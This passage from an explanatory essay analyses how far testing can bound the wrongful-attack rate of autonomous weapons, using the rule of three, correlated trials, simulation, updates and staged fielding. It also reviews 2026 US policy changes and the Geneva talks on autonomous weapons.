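If a weapon has a fixed chance *p* of making a wrongful attack in each engagement, the probability that it makes none in *n* independent test engagements is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When testers see none, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability is 5%. Any higher value would make that result even less likely.

Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for very short runs.

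| Faultless engagements | 95% upper limit on the rate of wrongful attacks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

At 20 live engagements a day, 30,000 engagements would take more than four years. If one wrongful attack occurs during testing, the testers need about 47,000 engagements to show the same rate, and if two occur, about 63,000.

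The weapon's true error rate may be far below the limit. A weapon that completes 300 test engagements without an error may have a true rate of one in a million, but those tests can't distinguish it from a weapon with a rate of one in 200.

Testers learn nothing about wrongful attacks, even from 30,000 trials, unless they also put buses, tractors and friendly vehicles on the range and run some trials with no valid target.

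Testers also need to choose whether to count wrongful attacks per vehicle examined or per mission, because a rate that looks low per vehicle can be much higher per mission. For example, if a weapon wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in every 10,000 it examines, and it examines 500 vehicles in each mission, it will make a wrongful attack in about 5% of missions.

Independence is a harder condition to meet. Trials on the same day share weather, light and range, so the later ones add less information. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per day and *r* is the correlation between trials on the same day. If testers run 300 trials a day for 100 days and the correlation is 0.1, their 30,000 trials provide as much information as about 970 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 1 in 320 instead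 of 1 in 10,000.

Testers can find a fault even when the system does not fail during a test. A thousand one-hour runs of the Patriot would have produced no failure from the clock error, but a tester who measured the shift of the range gate in a single run could have calculated when the system would stop tracking. Inspecting the code could have revealed the fault without any firing. Such methods work best when engineers understand the program's calculations. They help less with a neural network, because its adjustable values have no individual meaning that an inspector could check.

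### Simulation, updates and an enemy who adapts

In simulation, a developer can run a million engagements with different weather, vehicles and sensor failures. If none ends in a wrongful attack, the rate in the simulation is probably below 3 in a million. The directive calls for automated tools of this kind, whenever feasible, to check changed software.

But the result covers only the causes of error that the simulation includes. If the simulation doesn't model how a hot radiator looks to an infrared camera, more runs won't show how often radiators cause errors. Only live trials can set an upper limit on the rate of errors from causes the simulation leaves out, and 300 live trials can only lower that limit to about 1 in 100. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that few remain.

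Software updates create another difficulty, because a record of faultless engagements applies only to the version tested. If testers can run 1,000 engagements a month and developers release a new version every month, the tests of any one version cannot show a failure rate below 3 in 1,000.

Engineers can reasonably argue that a small change leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but only if they know what the change affects. If Skeel is right about the Patriot, the new time conversion was itself correct, so a reviewer who looked only at the new lines might have found nothing wrong.

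The directive calls for testers to identify new operating states after a change to the system. An operating state describes the system's status through conditions such as whether the link is working and whether the warhead is armed. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 possible states and more than a million changes from one state to another. An eleventh condition doubles the number of states and roughly quadruples the number of changes, so testers have to choose which ones to test.

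AI may soon let developers change software faster. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. This is a sensible minimum, but if AI multiplies the number of changes, reviewers will have less time for each unless the Pentagon hires more of them.

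An adapting enemy also weakens the statistics, because random trials are a poor way to find the weapon's worst cases. Suppose a certain pattern of netting always makes the software mistake a bus for a tank, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in any test scene. Testers who ran 30,000 trials would have a 74% chance of never seeing it. An enemy who discovered the pattern could drape it over every bus in a city.

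The directive partly addresses this by requiring tests against countermeasures. A separate team of testers can play the enemy and try to deceive the weapon, which is likely to reveal more than the same number of random trials. If they fail, that would be reassuring, but no formula like 3/*n* accounts for the ingenuity of a real opponent.

### Fielding a weapon in stages

An army can't run 30,000 live trials before it uses each new drone, but it can start with a few units in places with few civilians, keep an operator watching, and expand only if the results are good. This gives the army some of the evidence it couldn't get from tests.

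A commander can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand a weapon's use. Suppose the weapon has completed 300 test engagements without a wrongful attack, so the upper limit on its error rate is about 1%. If the commander wants to expect no more than one wrongful attack in the next stage, even if the true error rate is at that limit, the stage can include 100 engagements. If all 100 are faultless, the total rises to 400 and the stage after that can include 133. If every stage is faultless, the total grows by a third each time and reaches about 30,000 after 16 stages.

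This method is only a partial answer. It accepts that some wrongful attacks may occur, and it requires someone to find out what each weapon hit. If the drones are single-use and have no link to an operator, an army would have to inspect the targets or use a version that transmits video. Results from open farmland are also weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in a city, and an enemy may not develop countermeasures until the weapon is common. The commander should therefore return to a small stage whenever the setting changes.

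The directive requires data collection and monitoring after fielding, which staged fielding would need, but it doesn't prescribe a schedule of this kind.

### The new version ordered in June 2026

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It argues that AI can protect American troops and make operations more precise, with less harm to civilians.

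On 13 August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, treated the update as still to come. No revised text appears to be public, so it isn't possible to say what, if anything, has changed. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress may know of an update before the public does.

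The memorandum requires "rigorous" measures and doesn't call for weaker testing. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this is a high standard for image recognition, which often fails in unfamiliar conditions.

The memorandum also calls for all AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and results and take corrective action. Nobody can do this for a single-use drone that has no communications link after launch. Officials could reply that the definition applies to the whole system rather than to each drone, and that a commander who sees bad results can hold back the remaining drones. How quickly errors are corrected would depend heavily on which reading officials adopt.

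Critics worry more about the pace of the update. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Democratic Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, he also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He further asked whether officials had studied the risk of an enemy deliberately causing an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn a host country against American bases.

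NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that other Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to undermine safety protocols. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier Pentagon order implied the department would reassess its restraints on AI, which gives some grounds for the fear. The text is still unavailable, so the fear remains unproven.

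Definitions could matter as much as testing rules, because senior review applies only to weapons the directive classifies as autonomous. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. If the updated definitions counted every tank in a large area as one "specific target group", a drone that searched for tanks there could be reclassified as semi-autonomous and skip the review without any change to its software.

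### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, which range from passive sensors and jammers to guns and missiles. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If one part of the department has approved a system or accepted a test result, the others must use that approval or result. Legal reviews of the weapons should take no more than ten days once officials have the necessary information.

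The memo also allows interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, so troops can use a system before its long-term paperwork is complete. The department says the memo doesn't change the rules on how troops may use counter-drone systems in operations.

The Pentagon's main reason is that drones threaten American bases now. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a recent surge of unauthorized drone flights over military sites, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. In the corrected guidance of 5 November, Hegseth called small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time" and told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

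Delaying a weapon to test it can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new gun would prevent one death a month but has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 20 people. The expected loss from the fault is one life, while six people would die during a six-month test whom the gun would have saved, so immediate use is better even if the test were certain to find the fault. If the chance of a fault is 50%, the expected loss is ten lives and the test is worthwhile. But officials may have little idea which probability is closer to the truth until someone does the test.

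The rule against repeated reviews is reasonable when a second team would only examine the same evidence, but its safety depends on what counts as a material change. A gun that passed a review at a desert base may later be moved to a base near a civilian airport, with different aircraft overhead and other radars nearby. The move could change the chance of a wrongful attack even though the hardware and stated use are the same. According to Hawley, interference between radars contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. A review of a single battery would probably not have revealed that interference.

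The memo also gives officials more incentive to approve requests than to reject them. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, while ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one. This may overcome needless caution, but could also discourage people from raising doubts they can't yet prove. Requiring officials to sign for the risks they accept as well would make the incentives more even.

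Many counter-drone weapons that choose their own targets would qualify for the exemption for supervised local defence. The senior officials would therefore never assess them, and the ordinary tests and safety reviews would be the main check. Interim approvals could work as staged fielding if units recorded each engagement and officials made wider use depend on the results. An interim approval that simply lets troops use the weapon before the paperwork is finished adds no new evidence of safety.

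### A command for autonomous warfare

Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He argued that the US needs large numbers of cheap weapons as well as a few excellent ones. The newspaper also reports that experts fear unchecked AI development and rivalry between countries will increase the risk to global security.

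The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. The officials in charge want new powers from Congress, but say that Hegseth can delegate existing ones if Congress doesn't pass a law in time.

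National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a planned purchasing process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and stresses rapid testing and fielding. Closer contact between developers and operators could prevent some errors. Ding blamed the Dhahran failure partly on developers who didn't know how crews used the Patriot.

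A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Testers who belong to the command would understand its weapons and could work quickly. But the command's leaders would also be under pressure to field those weapons on time, and a test that reveals a serious fault would delay them. The directive currently requires an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to set standards for such tests and evaluate the results for the weapons that office oversees. Keeping that role would matter more if the command could run its own tests.

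The deadlines are already short. In guidance dated 1 October, the Army called for faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. A programme that started a year before then would have to run more than 80 engagements every day to reach 30,000.

### The talks in Geneva

The directive binds only American forces. In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva agreed on elements for an international instrument on autonomous weapons, and in November the talks received a mandate to develop one by 2028. An instrument can be a binding treaty or a political declaration with no legal force.

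The group had already concluded in 2023 that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its use. These limits resemble the American ones and would reduce errors for the same reasons. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a drone with a ten-minute limit in its software can look identical to one without it.

The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would deal with errors more directly than limiting the area where a weapon can operate, but states would have to decide how predictable a weapon must be. A weapon that completes 30,000 trials without a fault is predictable on average, but nobody can say which future engagement will go wrong. A workable ban would probably have to specify the tests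 a weapon must pass and the conditions in which the results apply.

The United States and Russia both resisted a ban in earlier rounds of talks. Russia opposed a new binding treaty, arguing that existing law was sufficient, while the US favoured voluntary commitments and proposed a political declaration in 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states want regulation or a ban, but that the US may feel compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do. Because the Geneva talks work by consensus, either country can block a rule that the other participants accept.
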